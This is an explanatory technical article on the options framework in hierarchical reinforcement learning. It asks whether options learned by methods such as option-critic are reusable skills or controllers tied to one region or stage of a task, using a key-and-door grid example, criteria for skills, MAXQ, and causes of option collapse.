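# Do the options learned in hierarchical reinforcement learning represent reusable skills?

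## How options work and why it is unclear what they represent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to collect a numerical reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's decisions between levels. An upper level picks one of several sub-policies, which then controls the agent for a stretch of time. The standard formal version of such a sub-policy is called an option. Researchers have long hoped that options learned from experience would be skills, meaning pieces of behaviour, such as opening a door, that an agent can reuse in other places and tasks. The formal definition does not guarantee this, and a trained option may be something narrower, such as the part of the agent that happens to operate in one room.

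### The options framework

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$, and receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is to find a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

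$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

An agent that has a single policy over these one-step, or primitive, actions is a flat agent.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended this picture with options. An option $o$ has three parts:

- an initiation set $I_o$, the states in which the option may start;
- an intra-option policy $\pi_o(a \mid s)$, which chooses primitive actions while the option runs;
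- a termination function $\beta_o(s)$, the probability that the option stops on arriving in state $s$.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, its policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and its termination function ends the option once the door has opened.

A second policy, $\mu(o \mid s)$, chooses among the options. Papers call it the policy over options or the high-level policy; "selector" is shorter. The usual way of running the two levels together is call-and-return execution:

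1. In state $s$, the selector picks an option $o$ from those whose initiation sets contain $s$, with probability $\mu(o \mid s)$.
2. The intra-option policy draws a primitive action from $\pi_o(\cdot \mid s)$. The environment returns a reward and a next state $s'$.
3. With probability $\beta_o(s')$ the option stops, and the selector chooses again from $s'$ as in step 1. Otherwise the same option carries on from $s'$ with step 2.

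Once an option starts, the selector cannot choose again until it ends. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes this commitment as a potential limitation of call-and-return, because the agent cannot change course halfway through an option, even if the option is no longer a good choice. In exchange, the selector has fewer decisions to make. If an option runs for $k$ steps, the selector can treat it as one long action with reward $R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$, followed by a new decision whose value it discounts by $\gamma^k$. Ordinary learning and planning algorithms then work on options much as they do on actions.

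The active option also carries information that the state does not, so an observer needs to know both to predict the agent's next action. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may prescribe different actions in the same intermediate state.

The definition is very permissive. A single primitive action counts as an option that always lasts one step, and a policy that solves an entire task and stops only at the end is also an option. None of the three parts refers to any other task or to any place the agent has not been. Sutton and colleagues listed transfer between subtasks and the source of subgoals among the issues their theory left open.

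Learned options often have less structure than the definition allows. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) assumes that every option is available in every state, and notes that most discovery methods do the same. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) gives every option the same fixed chance of stopping at each step. In the door-opening example, a reader can infer most of the option's purpose from its initiation set and termination function. When options can start anywhere and stop at random, the reader has to infer their purpose from how they behave.

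### A key, a door and a goal

In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a small grid world used as a standard test environment, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. The reward is sparse, which makes the task hard for classical methods. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) uses a 16 × 16 version in which a wall with one door separates the key in the left room from the goal in the right room.

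An environment with two rooms of 5 × 5 cells is enough for the argument. The agent can move up, down, left or right, pick up the key, and open the door if it has the key. It cannot drop the key or close the door. Reaching the goal ends the episode with a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Suppose a trained agent has two options, blue and orange, and takes the following path from the start S past the key K and through the door D to the goal G. The letter b marks cells the agent entered while running blue, and o marks those it entered while running orange.

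```
#############
#S....#.....#
#b....#.....#
#b...bDoooo.#
#b...b#...o.#
#Kbbbb#...oG#
#############
```

Blue runs for twelve steps: four moves to the key, one step to pick it up, six moves to the door and one step to open it. Blue then stops, the selector chooses orange, and orange takes eight moves through the doorway to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from the start is $0.99^{19}$, or about 0.83. The agent has solved the task by a shortest path, using each option for one continuous stretch.

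The blue option could be described as a skill for fetching keys. If that description is right, blue goes to wherever the key is, picks it up and takes it to the locked door, and it would do the same if the key were in another corner or another room, or if the agent needed it halfway through a longer task. A skill in this sense is an option that produces the same kind of effect in places, stages and tasks other than those in which it was learned. This definition still needs exact criteria before anyone can test it.

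But blue may just be the controller for the left room, which would make it a region-bound option. It would have learned which action to take in each of the room's 25 cells, with and without the key, and it would fetch the key only because the task in that room requires it. If the agent later had a reason to go back through the door, the selector would switch to blue again, even though there was no longer a key to fetch.

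Blue may instead be phase-bound, meaning that it is tied to the first stage of the task, which covers everything before the door opens, wherever that happens. If the agent then walked back through the door into the left room, the selector would keep running orange, unlike in the previous case, because the first stage would be over.

The last possibility is that blue may run in the left room only because orange is bad there. Orange might have learned to head right whatever its position, which works well beyond the wall but leaves the agent pushing against it in the left room. The selector would then have learned to avoid orange there and use whatever else was available, so blue need not be good at anything in particular. The border between the colours would mark where each option failed during training.

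There is good evidence that adding options can help an agent without making the individual options better. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) trained agents with one to eight options in a grid of four rooms, using option-critic, a method that learns options from the task reward alone. The grid is small enough to solve exactly, so they could list the optimal actions in every state and check whether each option had settled on a different one. On average, an option had done so in about 60% of states, and this share barely changed as options were added. But the share of states in which every option was wrong fell from 59% to 4%, and performance improved as it fell, because the selector more often had at least one usable option. More options still helped when Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after a single step, which removes any behaviour extended over time. A map of which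 option the selector picks in each state could still show neat patches, even if the selector is only avoiding options that fail there.

### Why the picture cannot decide

Between steps 12 and 13, the agent finishes with the key, the first stage of the task ends, and the agent leaves the left room. The option changes at the same time as all three, so the change is not evidence for one of them over the others. The same change would also appear if the orange option failed on the left side of the wall.

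The path in the picture also passes through only 21 of the grid's 101 reachable states: 25 with the agent in the left room before it has the key, 25 with the key in hand and the door still locked, and 51 with the door open. More paths from the same task would cover some of the others, and a return to the left room after the door had opened would be informative if it ever occurred. But no number of episodes will show what the blue option does when there is a key in the right room, because the task never puts one there.

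Even with full coverage, the colours would show which option the selector chose but little about what each option can do. The blue option could be very good at fetching keys anywhere, even though the selector has only needed it on the left. It could also be useless everywhere else, and the selector may have learned never to try it there.

Real agents show the same ambiguity. Bacon and colleagues coloured a ball's path through a maze by which of four options was active, and found that across many successful runs the agent consistently used the red option near the goal. That option might represent a region of the maze, the last stage of a successful episode, or a kind of movement, since the ball quite possibly has to move differently near the goal, for example by slowing down. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included the "up" button and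 the other for sequences that included "down". That looks more like a division by behaviour, though going up and going down also take the submarine to different parts of the screen. Bacon and colleagues accurately describe the maze options as showing "temporal extension and specialization", but we would expect that under all but the last of the readings above, and even the last is compatible with a path that looks specialised.

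### What options are supposed to be good for

Not every benefit of options depends on their being skills, so good performance does not resolve the ambiguity. Lintunen and Machado summarise the long-standing case for options as three benefits: they help exploration, speed up credit assignment, and let behaviour generalise to new situations. Klissarov and colleagues list the same three, calling the last one transfer, and add planning and interpretability.

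Exploration is the problem of finding rewarding behaviour. An agent that picks primitive actions at random tends to stay near its starting point, whereas one that commits to an option for a dozen steps ends up somewhere else. Lintunen and Machado report that in the game Private Eye, a single learned option took the player's character to a gun that otherwise requires about 600 correctly ordered decisions to reach. To help with exploration, an option only has to get the agent to useful places in the current task. In the grid, a blue option that works only in the left room brings the agent to an open door just as reliably as a true key-fetching skill would. Options may not be necessary for exploration, either. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, traced most of the advantage of hierarchical agents on a set of simulated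 robot tasks to better exploration, and found that flat agents with suitable exploration methods could compete with them.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. On the path above, a flat agent must assign credit among twenty decisions, and the selector among only two. This reduction depends on how long the options last, and would be the same even if blue worked nowhere else.

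The original paper on options demonstrates a closely related gain in planning. Sutton and colleagues built eight "hallway" options by hand for a grid of four rooms, two per room, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in its room to one of the two exits. They then ran value iteration, a planning method that sweeps repeatedly through the states, updating each state's estimated value from the values of the states reachable from it. Correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep with primitive actions and by one room per sweep with the hallway options. When the goal lay in a hallway, the options gave every state an accurate value after two sweeps. Each option's policy is defined only in its own room and the hallway leading into it, but the options remain useful when the goal moves elsewhere in the same grid. An option can therefore be reusable across tasks even if it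 can't be used in a new place.

Generalisation is different because the option itself has to work in situations not encountered in training. Its ability to do so depends partly on what it is trained to achieve. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) criticises the common practice of training options to reach entire states. It gives the example of a robot taking a cup from a cluttered table. If the subgoal includes the position of every object on the table, the robot needs a new option for each arrangement of the clutter. Likewise, if blue's subgoal were the exact state at step 12, including the agent's cell and the position of the door, blue would be useless on a map with the door one row lower.

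Some options seem to pass this harder test. Lintunen and Machado took an agent that had so far seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge in training, and ran two of its options in new rooms. One still moved right and went down ladders. The other still moved left, and used a pole much as it had used ropes in the first room. They call their evidence for the benefits of options anecdotal, and two selected options from one game are only a start. But unlike a high score, behavior in new rooms is the right kind of evidence that an option is a reusable skill.

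The field's vocabulary makes the difference between options and skills easy to miss. Lintunen and Machado introduce an option as "a skill, formalised as a policy paired with a termination condition", and many papers use the two words interchangeably. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "skill" only for options with local, reusable behaviour. Under the looser usage, a paper can report that an agent has learned eight skills when it has only shown that the agent has eight options.

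Whether an option is a reusable skill or is tied to one region of its training environment affects whether it is worth keeping. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly with a flat agent, and that reuse over many later tasks is one of the main ways to make up for this. If an option is tied to one region of the building where it was learned, an engineer who moves it to a new building will get little or no benefit from it.

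The other is whether a description of the agent in terms of its options is true. Klissarov and colleagues list interpretability among the possible benefits of hierarchy, since people can follow steps like "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" far more easily than a stream of joint forces, and can correct the agent at that level. This works only if the labels are right. "It fetches the key, then it goes to the goal" fits all twenty steps above. Anyone relying on that description would expect blue to cope with a key in the right room. But if blue is region-bound, it has not learned what to do in any cell there.

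## What would make an option a skill

Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning use "skill" in at least three ways. In the loosest sense, a skill is any behaviour that lasts more than one step, so the blue option in the key-and-door grid is a skill whatever it has learned. Klissarov and colleagues note that the field has mostly used the word in this informal way. Some recent work also applies it to the number or vector that selects which behaviour a shared policy produces.

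*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* uses "skill" only for local, reusable behaviour, and it ties reuse to what an option takes as input. It gives each option a domain, the set of states over which its policy and termination function are defined. If the domain is task-independent, the option can run in any task whose situations map into it. For instance, a policy for unlocking doors should take the abstract concepts of key and door as input and ignore the door's colour and the key's shape. The paper also compares small mazes that share no states when each state describes the whole maze. Two of them contain a vertical corridor, and when each state describes only the corridor, the states match exactly, so a policy for going up one corridor works in the other.

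In *Building Portable Options*, Konidaris and Barto similarly distinguished problem-space, the state space of the task at hand, from agent-space, a set of features that keep their meaning from one task to the next. In the grid, "the agent is in row 4, column 3" belongs to problem-space and "there is a key two cells to the left" belongs to agent-space. A suitable input makes reuse possible but does not guarantee it. An option that receives only the positions of nearby keys and walls could still fail in a room with an unfamiliar layout if it was trained in just one room.

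The strictest use of "skill" is in *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019), which trains options to stop in a small number of states. It calls such options goal-directed, because their purpose is to reach a certain part of the state space, and contrasts them with skills, which "abstract behaviors that apply *anywhere* in the state space". The hallway options that Sutton and colleagues built by hand would not be skills in this sense, however many tasks they were used in. "Anywhere" is too strong if taken literally, since an option for opening doors can only work where there is a door. It is more reasonable to require that an option work wherever its effect is possible.

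### Six criteria

To turn any of these definitions into a test, an experimenter first has to name the effect an option is supposed to have. For blue, this might be "the agent has the key and the door is open". Let $p_o(e \mid C)$ be the fraction of starting situations in a set $C$ from which option $o$ brings about effect $e$ before it stops. Most of the criteria below compare this fraction across different sets of starts, so an option can meet them to different degrees. If blue succeeds from 95% of starts in the left room and 60% of starts in unfamiliar rooms, it is much closer to being a skill than an option that scores 95% and 5%. These numbers also need to be compared with a baseline, because an agent moving at random in a small room will sometimes pick up the key too.

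**Consistent effect from varied starts.** Dietterich, in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, gives an exact version. MAXQ is a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks by hand, and the agent learns a policy for each. Some of the variables that describe a state are irrelevant to a subtask's result if, for any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ that differ only in those variables,

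$$P(s' \mid s_1, o) = P(s' \mid s_2, o) \quad \text{for every end state } s'.$$

In Dietterich's example, a taxi has to collect a passenger, and a good policy for this subtask ends with the taxi at the passenger's location wherever the taxi starts. The entropy $H(X_f \mid o)$ of the state $X_f$ in which option $o$ ends measures how consistent the outcome is, and it is zero if the option always ends in the same state. Harutyunyan and colleagues pool all the starting states when they compute it, since otherwise an option could end somewhere different from each start and still count as perfectly predictable. This measure is too strict for skills, though, because a good key-fetching option ends in different cells on different maps. The named effect, having the key, is what should stay constant.

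**Independence from place.** To test whether the blue option depends on place, we have to run it somewhere it has not trained, with everything its effect requires, such as a key in the right-hand room and a locked door in another wall. Starting it from other cells of the left-hand room does not test this.

**Independence from stage.** This test keeps the surroundings the same and changes the history. The taxi's best route to a given square is the same with or without a passenger, so a good navigation option should take that route in both cases. For blue, the equivalent test would be a longer task in which the agent opens one door and later needs a second key. An option could work in every room and still fail this test if it had only run before any door was open.

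**Insensitivity to irrelevant features.** Dietterich splits the variables describing the state into a relevant part $x$ and an irrelevant part $y$. The split is valid for a subtask if, for every action or smaller subtask $j$ that it can call,

$$P(x', y', N \mid x, y, j) = P(x', N \mid x, j)\,P(y' \mid y, j),$$

where $N$ is the number of steps that $j$ takes, and if the expected reward collected while $j$ runs does not depend on $y$. In other words, $y$ can change, but it never affects what happens to $x$, how long this takes or what it pays. The position of the goal is irrelevant to fetching the key, and the position of the walls is not. Whether the key's shape matters depends on whether every key fits every door. Once the experimenter has settled which features are irrelevant, the drop in $p_o$ when those features change measures how far the option falls short.

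**A useful stopping point.** An option that fetches the key and then wanders off is hard to use. Low entropy in where an option stops does not guarantee a useful stop, because an option that always ends in the same useless corner has zero entropy. In Konidaris and Barto, *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, the agent learns its options backwards from the goal, and each option aims for states from which the next one can succeed. This makes every stop useful for the current task, but perhaps not for another. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* points out that the best policy for a subtask taken alone can be worse for the task as a whole. For example, an option for leaving a room with two exits does best by taking the nearer one, but this wastes steps if the goal lies beyond the other. Training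 the option to favour the farther exit would fix this, but would make the option worse if the goal moved beyond the nearer one.

**Value in a new task** is how much a frozen option changes how quickly or how well an agent learns something new. This criterion is needed because a primitive action does well on most of the others. "Move right" has the same effect in any room with space to move, at any stage and against any background, and it always stops on time. *Predictive Representations* describes a trade-off in which short options apply in many states but leave the selector with almost as much to learn as before, while long options contain more behaviour but apply in fewer situations.

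Being useful in a new task is not enough to make an option a skill either. When Harutyunyan and colleagues added options with random policies and random stopping to a four-room grid, planning was still faster than with primitive actions alone, but nobody would call those options skills. An option is a skill to the extent that its effect persists across changes in start, place, stage and irrelevant detail. Whether the skill is worth having depends on where it stops and how useful it is in new tasks.

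### What the training task leaves unobserved

The four-room grid that Liu and Jing used has 103 states besides the goal, so an agent with four options has 412 option-state pairs, counting each option once for every state in which it could run. Suppose the selector chooses again at every step and is greedy, meaning that it always picks the option with the highest estimated value. Then only one option ever acts in each state, and an observer who watches the agent until it has visited every state sees only 103 of the pairs. A claim that one of the options is a skill is about the other 309 pairs, which the observer never sees.

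Replacing the policies in those 309 pairs with random moves, while leaving the selector alone, would not change the agent's behavior from any start or its return. But it could turn four competent options into four fragments, each of which works only where the selector picks it. So no one could distinguish the two agents by their returns or by any number of recorded episodes.

Real agents show somewhat more than this, because an option that runs for several steps can enter states where the selector would have chosen a different one, and because selectors often make some random choices. Liu and Jing's selector chose randomly in a tenth of its decisions. But an option that keeps running reaches only states along its own paths from where the selector started it, and those states are a poor sample for judging what it can do.

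Liu and Jing checked every option in every state, whether or not the selector would choose it there. In one version of the task, with four options, the selector chose an option that took a right action in about 52% of states. In 33% it chose a wrong option although at least one of the others was right, and in the remaining 16% all four were wrong. A typical option was wrong in about 59% of states, so the options must have been right in only about 37% of the cases where they were not chosen. Judging the options only where they were chosen would therefore overstate how often they were right, while also missing a right option in a third of states. Taking a right action towards one fixed goal is a much weaker requirement than being a skill, but the same problem applies to any ability inferred from behaviour.

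Even a table of all 412 pairs would describe only one map with one goal, and a complete table for the two-room grid would contain no pair with a key in the right room.

### The case for decomposition without reuse

Calling blue "only" a controller for the left room assumes that reuse is what makes an option worth having. MAXQ is the strongest argument against this. In Dietterich's taxi task, a taxi drives around a grid of 25 squares, picks up a passenger at one of four locations and delivers them to one of four destinations. The passenger can be at any of the four locations or in the taxi, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. With six actions in each state, a flat agent has to learn 3,000 values.

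The MAXQ hierarchy has one subtask for getting the passenger and one for delivering them, and both call a third, which navigates to a given location. The passenger's destination is irrelevant while the taxi is on its way to pick them up, and navigation depends only on the taxi's position and the target location. By leaving out whatever is irrelevant to each subtask, Dietterich reduced the 3,000 values to 632. In experiments on a noisy version of the task, the hierarchical agent also learned much faster than the flat one. Both gains came within a single task, with no transfer to another.

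Getting and delivering reuse the same navigation subtask, but this accounts for little of the saving. A separate copy of navigation would need at most 400 values, one for each combination of 25 squares, four targets and four moves. The hierarchy would then have about 1,030 values, still roughly a third of the flat agent's.

Konidaris and Barto found a similar benefit with learned options. Their agents had to steer a ball around obstacles and into a hole, in a task with continuous positions and speeds, where an agent can only approximate the value of each state. Agents that learned chains of options did significantly better than flat agents within 50 episodes. Agents given finished options from the same task at the start did well almost immediately, so the benefit came from the options themselves and not from the process of learning them. Each option's policy was valid only on one segment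 of the route and needed only 256 features per action, compared with 625 for the agent's overall value function. The options helped because each was limited to its own region and didn't have to represent the whole task.

Hierarchy can help an agent learn even a single task when it has a limited number of episodes. Dietterich's taxi learned faster because each part had less to learn. Klissarov and colleagues offer an analogy that seems to suggest hierarchy is overhead for a single task. A programmer with plenty of time who cares about only one task might do best to write it in assembly language, and high-level modules become worthwhile when there are many programs to write. But the analogy assumes plenty of time, which an agent with few episodes doesn't have.

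The more serious limitation is that dividing a task does not produce these savings automatically. When every subtask kept all the variables, the MAXQ hierarchy needed 14,000 values for the taxi task, far more than the flat agent, and learned more slowly. The programmer had also specified the subtasks and which variables each could leave out, and a learned option often has neither specified for it. If blue receives the whole grid as input through a network as large as a flat agent's, confining it to the left room need not save anything. Konidaris and Barto expected no benefit from their method where a simple approximation can represent a good solution, and the two-room grid is so small that a table can store the solution exactly.

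Specialisation does not lead to reuse by itself either. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) defines a module as something specialised for one purpose "for which it is reused consistently". It cites findings that ordinary neural networks can develop specialised parts but tend not to reuse a given part for similar sub-tasks. A left-room controller would be a module in the weaker sense of a separate part with its own job. That is enough for someone with a single task to solve, provided the division makes the task easier to learn, but not for someone who wants to use blue in another building.

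### Options tied to a place that every task needs

Some options fit neither description well. Suppose a delivery robot works in one building and has an option for going to its charger. The option works from any room, whether or not the robot is carrying a parcel, and stops in the right place. Every delivery task in the building eventually needs it. But it would be useless in a different building, because it consists of learned routes to one spot.

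Harutyunyan and colleagues would call this a goal-directed option, not a skill, but their experiments show that such options can help with goals other than their own targets. They built sets of four options, each aimed at a fixed location in the four-room grid, and measured how quickly planning improved, averaged over every possible goal position. Planning generally improved faster when the options stopped at their targets more reliably. Konidaris and Barto's paper on skill chaining treats options as portable whenever later tasks have the same state space, and requires shared features only when the state spaces differ.

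Most of the disagreement goes away if anyone who calls an option a skill also states the range over which it can be reused. The charger option is reusable across tasks and stages, but only within one building. That is enough for an owner who will keep the robot there, but of little use to a manufacturer who wants to ship the same option to a hundred customers. A hallway option is reusable across many tasks, but only in a single room.

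The option's effect remains uncertain. "Reaches the charger" and "reaches the north-east corner of the storeroom" describe the same behaviour as long as the charger stays in that corner, and no delivery task in the building will distinguish them. If somebody moves the charger down the corridor, an option with the first effect will take the robot to the charger's new location, while an option with the second will take it to an empty corner.

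## Options learned from the reward of a single task

Option-critic trains the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the selector together, using only the reward of the task at hand. Bacon and colleagues designed the method so that an engineer has to choose only the number of options and need not supply subgoals, extra rewards, demonstrations or further tasks. Any reusable skill that results is a by-product of getting better at that one task.

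### How option-critic trains an option

The method uses gradient ascent, which means that it repeatedly changes the agent's parameters by a small amount in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. To find that direction, it keeps estimates of three values:

- $Q_U(s, o, a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ while running option $o$;
- $Q(s, o)$, the average of $Q_U(s, o, a)$ over the actions that option $o$ might take in $s$;
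- $V(s)$, the return to expect if the selector makes a fresh choice in $s$.

When the agent arrives in a state $s'$ with option $o$ running, the option either carries on or stops, so the value of arriving is

$$U(o, s') = (1 - \beta_o(s'))\,Q(s', o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s').$$

Bacon and colleagues derive two gradients from this. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the intra-option policies, the intra-option policy gradient is

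$$\sum_{s,o} d(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_U(s,o,a), \qquad d(s,o) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(S_t = s, O_t = o).$$

The weight $d(s,o)$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ with option $o$ running, with later visits counting for less. Wherever an option runs, the update raises an action's probability more when the whole-task return that follows is higher. When the agent steps towards the key under the blue option, the value of that step includes the return from later walking to the goal under the orange option. Methods that train each option on its own subgoal leave out these later effects, and Bacon and colleagues present including them as an advantage of their approach.

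The termination gradient, for parameters $\vartheta$ of the termination functions, is

$$-\sum_{s',o} d'(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s').$$

Here $d'$ is the same kind of weight, but for each state paired with the option that was running when the agent arrived there. The advantage $A(s', o)$ is the gain from continuing option $o$ compared with choosing again. The update makes the option more likely to stop in $s'$ if the advantage is negative, and less likely if it is positive.

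Just after blue opens the door, the goal is eight moves away. The selector would choose orange, so $V = 0.99^7 \approx 0.932$. If continuing with blue would mean bumping into a wall once before it stopped, then $Q = 0.99^8 \approx 0.923$. The advantage is about −0.009, so the update raises blue's chance of stopping there.

### Why the objective does not reward reuse

Both gradients increase only the expected return "in the current task". A blue option that can fetch a key in any room earns the same return on the training map as one that has only learned what to do in the left room, so option-critic's objective does not favor either.

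The weights in the gradients have the same effect. If a pair of state and option never occurs, its weight is zero, so an option that stores its policy in a table keeps its initial policy in that state. In a neural network, states share parameters, so training blue in the left room will also change what it does elsewhere. That change might be useful, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it is.

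The intra-option gradient also does little to make options differ. In most states, the best action for the task is the same whichever option is running, so the gradient pushes every option that spends time in a state towards the same action. Options can still learn different policies if they start out different or run in different states. But with enough experience in every state, four options could all learn the same good policy without any loss of return.

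Options learned from the reward of a single task may still be reusable skills. If the map changes in every episode, an option that works only in one room will earn less reward than one that responds to walls and keys. This pressure towards reuse comes from the variety within the task, so a flat agent would face it as much as an agent trained with option-critic.

### What the learned options looked like

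Bacon and colleagues trained an agent in a grid of four rooms, with the goal in the east doorway and a random starting cell. Whether the agent had four options or eight, the options were more likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. This supports reading the options as a modular decomposition, in which one option takes over from another at the borders between rooms. It is also consistent with options that head for doorways, which could be reusable for other goals in the same grid, like the hallway options that Sutton and colleagues built by hand. But the result only shows where the options stop, not what they would do in a different grid.

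Option-critic does not reliably produce the doorway pattern, either. *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) reports the pattern again. But *Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) describes training option-critic in four rooms with a selector that always chose at random, and there the options stopped everywhere and did not specialise by room. *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) shows an agent, in a version with a neural network, that used one of its four options 88% of the time and never used two of them. The three experiments differ in their selectors, networks and rewards, so a reader can't assume that option-critic will find the doorways of a new map.

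In the Pinball maze, one option regularly ran near the goal. The ball always started in the top left corner and the goal was always in the bottom right, so being near the goal coincided with being near the end of a successful episode. The picture therefore fits an option tied to that region of the maze as well as it fits one tied to that phase of the episode. It doesn't separately support a skill such as braking, because there is only one target to brake for.

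Of the three pictures, the Seaquest one is the best evidence that the options are divided by behaviour. Bacon and colleagues describe the switch it shows between the "up" and "down" options as typical, which suggests that the same two options kept returning during play. This is evidence against each option being tied to one phase of the game, but the options could still be divided by depth. Even if they are divided by behaviour, an option that mostly goes up may be little more than a longer version of the "up" action, and add as little as "move right" does in the grid. Their main Atari agents also had eight options, while the solution they found easy to interpret had only two.

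The clearest example of options tied to one stage of an episode comes from simulated walking and hopping robots. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the standard tasks, one of two options built up speed at the start of an episode and never ran again. But this option might be a skill for accelerating from rest, which the robot needed only once because it was at rest only at the start. Stopping the robot mid-episode to see whether the option runs again would help to distinguish these explanations. When Klissarov and colleagues put slippery blocks in a hopping robot's path, the agent used one option to hop where no block was near and both options to get past a block. The choice of option there followed the surroundings, which is harder to explain by the stage of the episode alone.

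### Why options collapse

Kamat and Precup list three forms of option collapse: options shrink to single actions, one option takes over the whole task, or several options become nearly identical. The first follows fairly directly from the termination gradient. If the selector is greedy, $V(s)$ is the value of the best option in $s$, so that option has an advantage of zero and every other option has a negative one. Updates therefore either raise the chance of stopping or leave it unchanged.

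Noise in the value estimates makes this worse because, as Harutyunyan and colleagues point out, it will often make another option look better. Stopping too early doesn't reduce the reward, because the selector can pick the same option again in the same state. Bacon and colleagues expected options to become shorter, since primitive actions are enough to solve any task of this kind.

In their Atari experiments, they countered this by adding a margin of 0.01 to the advantage, which makes an option less likely to stop if its value is within 0.01 of the best. In the grid, one wasted step after the door opens lowers the return by about 0.009, so the blue option would continue. Two wasted steps would lower it by about 0.019, and the blue option would become more likely to stop. If the reward for reaching the goal were 100 instead of 1, a single wasted step would lower the return by about 0.9, and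 the margin would make almost no difference. The border between the blue and orange parts of the path therefore depends partly on the margin the designer chose and on the units of the reward.

Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, varied this margin for a simulated robot in a four-room maze. Each row below averages five runs, cut off at about 500,000 training steps.

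| Margin | Average option length (steps) | Shortest path to goal (steps) | Training steps before learning settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 31.4 | 91,826 |
| 0.01 | 4.96 | 32.0 | 112,610 |
| 0.05 | 8.66 | 33.8 | 239,665 |
| 0.10 | 33.4 | 41.8 | 500,336 |

Without a margin, the options collapsed almost completely, yet the robot learned fastest and found a path as good as the one it found with the usual margin of 0.01. A good score therefore doesn't show that the options last long enough to be useful. The result also fits Liu and Jing's finding that the learned termination rule contributes nothing to option-critic's gains. With the largest margin, options lasted for whole stretches of the route, but the route got longer.

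Takeover by one option has a different cause. Only the running option gets direct training, so an option that is slightly better early on runs more often and improves more than the others. Kamat and Precup saw this in simulated robots with two options, where one was soon in control nearly all the time, leaving what was effectively a flat agent with an unused option. The usual remedies for collapse prevent some of these failures, but each one favors some property other than reuse.

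### Remedies that change when options stop

*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), a follow-up to option-critic, introduced a deliberation cost, a penalty for switching options. The agent maximises its return minus $\eta$ times the total switching penalty, so the problem becomes an ordinary task with a lower reward whenever a switch occurs. In their 2017 robot experiments, Klissarov and colleagues added $\eta$ to the advantage in the termination gradient, where Bacon and colleagues had put their margin. There, $\eta$ sets how much better another option has to be before it replaces the current one.

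A deliberation cost favours options that last longer. The path in the grid contains one switch, from blue to orange. If the orange option learned to follow the whole path itself, the agent would avoid the cost of that switch and score higher. The cost therefore discourages options from shrinking but encourages a single option to take over the task. In four rooms, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that options trained with a deliberation cost tended to have a termination probability stuck at zero or one.

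Choosing the cost is also difficult. Klissarov and colleagues found that gains did not rise in proportion to $\eta$, partly because the scale of returns varies between tasks and during training. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the single fixed penalty with a learned cost for each state-option pair. This could make the agent switch options at better points, but it still only affects when an option stops.

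The Termination Critic, by Harutyunyan and colleagues, takes the task reward out of the stopping decision altogether, and trains each option to end in a predictable place. For this it needs a model of where options end. If $P_o(f \mid s)$ is the probability that option $o$, now in state $s$, will stop in state $f$, then

$$P_o(f \mid s) = \beta_o(s)\,\mathbf{1}[f = s] + (1 - \beta_o(s)) \sum_{s'} p_o(s' \mid s)\, P_o(f \mid s'),$$

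where $p_o(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the option's policy, and $\mathbf{1}[f = s]$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. The option either stops at once or takes a step and continues from the next state.

The agent learns this model from experience and uses it to adjust the termination function. Roughly, an option becomes more likely to stop in states where it often ends, and less likely to stop in states from which it would probably reach a more common end point. The agent still learns the intra-option policies from the task reward.

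Any single end state would satisfy this objective equally well. In a small test problem, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that learning favoured end states that the option visited often. Blue might learn to stop in the cell beside the door, which is useful on this map but not on one with the door elsewhere.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained agents in four rooms with a goal that moved among eight locations. The selector's value estimates depended on the goal's location, but the options had no access to it. They then used the learned options to plan routes to every possible goal. Options from the Termination Critic did about as well as the better sets of options built to reach randomly chosen cells, while options trained with a deliberation cost were only slightly better than primitive actions. The Termination Critic's result is probably due in part to the moving goal, since the agents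 trained on more than a single fixed task.

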